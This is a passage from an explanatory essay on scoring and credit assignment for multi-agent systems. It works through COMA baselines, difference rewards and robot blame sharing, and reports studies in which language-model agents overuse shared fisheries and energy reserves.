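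Performance became optimal when the researchers treated each leader and its followers as one unit and rewarded the unit's joint marginal effect. A program could also find the units by checking which agents' choices were correlated. When the researchers switched it on at week 500, the total quickly rose to the maximum. Grouping also led to the best outcome when payoffs were random, though only after a temporary drop. This is good evidence for scoring closely linked copies together, although real copies won't always make identical choices.

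### Why a baseline leaves training unchanged

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that a suitable default action can be hard to choose, and that difference rewards usually require extra simulations. Their method, COMA, avoids both. It trains a network called a critic to estimate the total future reward, Q, for any combination of actions. An agent's score is

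A = Q(actual actions) − the average of Q over the actions this agent might have taken.

The average weights each action by its probability and holds the other agents' actions fixed. Suppose an instance uses 20 watts with a probability of 10 percent and 10 watts otherwise, while the other instances use 10 watts each. The expected total is 20,001 watts, so the instance's COMA score is −9 when it uses 20 watts and +1 when it uses 10.

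Training of this kind, called policy gradient training, makes actions with good scores more likely. For an action a with probability π(a), the adjustment to the model is the score times ∇log π(a), where ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's parameters. Subtracting a baseline b from every score changes the average adjustment by

−b × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = −b × Σ ∇π(a) = −b × ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. Adding a constant b to every score therefore has no net effect, as long as b does not depend on the agent's own action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes this condition.

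The example confirms this. If the single parameter is the probability of using 20 watts, the slope of log π is 1/0.1 = 10 when the instance uses 20 watts and −1/0.9 ≈ −1.11 when it uses 10.

| | Uses 10 W (90%) | Uses 20 W (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the total power, as a score | −20,000 | −20,010 | −20,001 |
| Adjustment from that score | +22,222 | −200,100 | −10 |
| COMA score | +1 | −9 | 0 |
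| Adjustment from the COMA score | −1.1 | −90 | −10 |

Training on either score makes the instance less likely to use 20 watts, by the same amount on average. But the individual adjustments from the total are very large and mostly cancel, so training on it needs many more samples to find the average.

Foerster and colleagues let all their agents share one set of parameters, as copies of an AI model do. Training adds up the adjustments from all the agents, and the sum changes the shared policy in the direction that improves the expected total. Marginal scores can therefore train a policy for a thousand copies, even though each score concerns only one of them.

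However, the adjustments only reflect small changes to the policy. In the example with background jobs, if training starts with all thousand instances running, stopping one saves 10 watts, so training would leave the jobs running. Varying the load during training would help. If the number of instances is equally likely to be anything from 951 to 1,000, removing one saves 510 watts in one of the 50 cases and 10 watts in the other 49, for an average of 20 watts.

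The table also shows why marginal scores are a poor test of whether the total is acceptable. COMA scores average zero whatever the total is. If the operator installed servers that each drew 1,000 watts when idle instead of 500, the total would rise to 30,000 watts, but every COMA score would stay the same. Judging whether the servers use too much power requires measuring the total itself.

COMA performed significantly better on average than similar methods in simulated battles from the video game StarCraft. Baselines like COMA's are still widely used, according to *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

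### Marginal credit in teams of language models

Several papers from 2026 apply marginal credit to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) recommends it to counter free-riding, where an agent gets the team's reward without contributing, but notes that generating a long alternative text for every agent takes too much computation. It uses baselines that need less computation and that it can often calculate from the same run.

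*The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that estimates are less necessary for language models than for robots. Returning a physical environment to an earlier moment is hard or impossible, but a team of language models can be rerun from any point in its written record. For teams whose members act in sequence, *COSAC* (2026) gives each agent credit for its effect on later agents as well as its direct contribution. Applied to harm, this method would count against an instance any extra work that it persuades others to do.

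Marginal credit doesn't always help. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained agents that each described one region of a medical image and another agent that combined their descriptions. The researchers tried rewarding each regional agent by how much difference removing its description made, but the reports were slightly worse than with one shared reward. The combining agent was not used to missing descriptions, so the difference partly measured how well it handled a missing one. The team was also small, so there was probably less noise for marginal credit to remove.

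### Robots that share a penalty

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, tested a rule whose scores do sum to the total. They studied robots that cause little or no harm alone but cause harm together. For example, one robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without a problem, but several doing so at once block human workers.

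A central program calculates a penalty for the robots' joint behavior and divides the blame among them. For each robot, it adds the largest possible penalty to the reduction the robot could have achieved by itself, and halves the result. It then scales these numbers so that they sum to the actual penalty. Suppose the actual penalty is 6 and the largest possible is 10. Robots A and B could each have lowered the penalty by 2, and robot C could not have lowered it. Before scaling, A and B each get 6 and C gets 5, so their final shares are about 2.1, 2.1 and 1.8.

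| Robot | Reduction it could have achieved | Before scaling | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 2.12 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2.12 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1.76 |
| Sum | 4 | 17 | 6 |

The method makes the shares sum to 6 by giving C a good deal of blame for something it could not improve. Even so, it led to lower penalties than difference rewards did in simulations of three environments with up to 100 robots. The researchers also tried it on two small wheeled robots making deliveries in a room with marked areas where side effects occurred.

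| Method | Average side-effect encounters |
|---|---|
| No penalty for side effects | 40.33% |
| Difference reward | 38.86% |
| Shares of blame, extended to new situations | 10.33% |

The robot test somewhat exaggerates the advantage of sharing blame, because that method also included a model that predicted penalties in new situations. Sharing blame without that model also beat the difference reward in the simulations, so the model can't be the whole explanation. But Rustagi and Saisubramanian used an unusual version of the difference reward, which subtracts the largest penalty the robot could have caused. Their robots also calculated new plans from fixed penalties instead of learning gradually, so the results don't contradict the argument about training gradients.

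### Language models that share a lake

In the GovSim experiments, reported in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues had five AI agents manage a shared resource for up to twelve simulated months. In one version, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each agent decides privately how much to catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each agent as running its own instance of the same model.

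If every agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If one agent catches 11 instead, the lake refills only to 98 tons, and the group has to catch 2 tons less the next month to restore it. If the agents share that loss equally, each gives up 0.4 tons, so the agent that took the extra ton is 0.6 tons ahead, while the group has lost a ton. The equal-share rule creates the same incentive.

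Most of the 15 language models did badly. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for all twelve months in only 53.3 percent of runs, and several smaller models used it up in the first month. Adding a greedy newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents lowered the survival rate to 33.3 percent. Agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource 22 percent more than agents that could.

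Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. Like the joint-effect rule, the sentence changes the decision unit from one agent's catch to a policy that all five follow. But it also included the sustainable amount, which many of the models could not reliably work out, so some of the improvement may have come from having the right number.

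*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in a similar fishery propose and vote on rules that the simulation then enforced. When fish were abundant, this raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed all five, a shortage that no catch limit could fix.

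### Larger groups and scarcer resources

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. They told each copy to maintain its own electricity supply, warned it that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the group, and did not let the copies communicate. Together the copies needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from the reserve, which refilled fastest when half full. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled, and ran each of three models ten times in each condition.

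| Fastest refill per round | Average shortfall below the half-full level |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0–0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 13–36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39–58% |

In the last row, the copies needed only 1.83 kWh more than the reserve could replace, less than half a kilowatt-hour each. Yet the reserve practically ran out in 29 of 30 runs, and nearly all of the resulting shortages came in the second half. There were 180 runs in total, including those for two further conditions. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but did not clearly change it for the GPT or Grok models.

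Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what ideal decision makers would do. A planner choosing one policy for all four copies preserves the reserve. Selfish agents that each choose their best policy, given the others' policies, also preserve it if they care enough about later rounds, but slightly less patient agents don't. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, and charging each agent correctly for its effect might not prevent it if the agents plan badly. The study did not test any remedies.

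Group size also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write strategies for simple games, some selfish and some for the good of the group. Then 512 simulated users gradually copied the model and attitude of users who earned more. In one game, a contribution of 1 unit becomes 2 units, which the group divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, although the group as a whole receives 2 units in both cases.

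| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

The percentages are on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. Selfish strategies dominated all three games in the larger groups. Willis and colleagues compare the situation to many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everyone under heavy use. They don't treat the results as a forecast, since real users may not copy whoever earns the most.

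None of these experiments compares all five scoring rules, and none tests a fixed limit combined with marginal charges. Wolpert and colleagues compared equal, global and marginal rewards, but with very simple learning programs. Rustagi and Saisubramanian compared shares of blame with difference rewards, but on robots. The experiments with language models and shared resources varied the supply, the instructions, the group size or the agents' power to make rules, but did not compare ways of charging agents for their use. GovSim's lake would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could charge an agent 2 tons for each ton it catches above 10 in some runs and 0.4 tons in others, add a fixed limit to half the runs of each kind, and count how often the fish survive.
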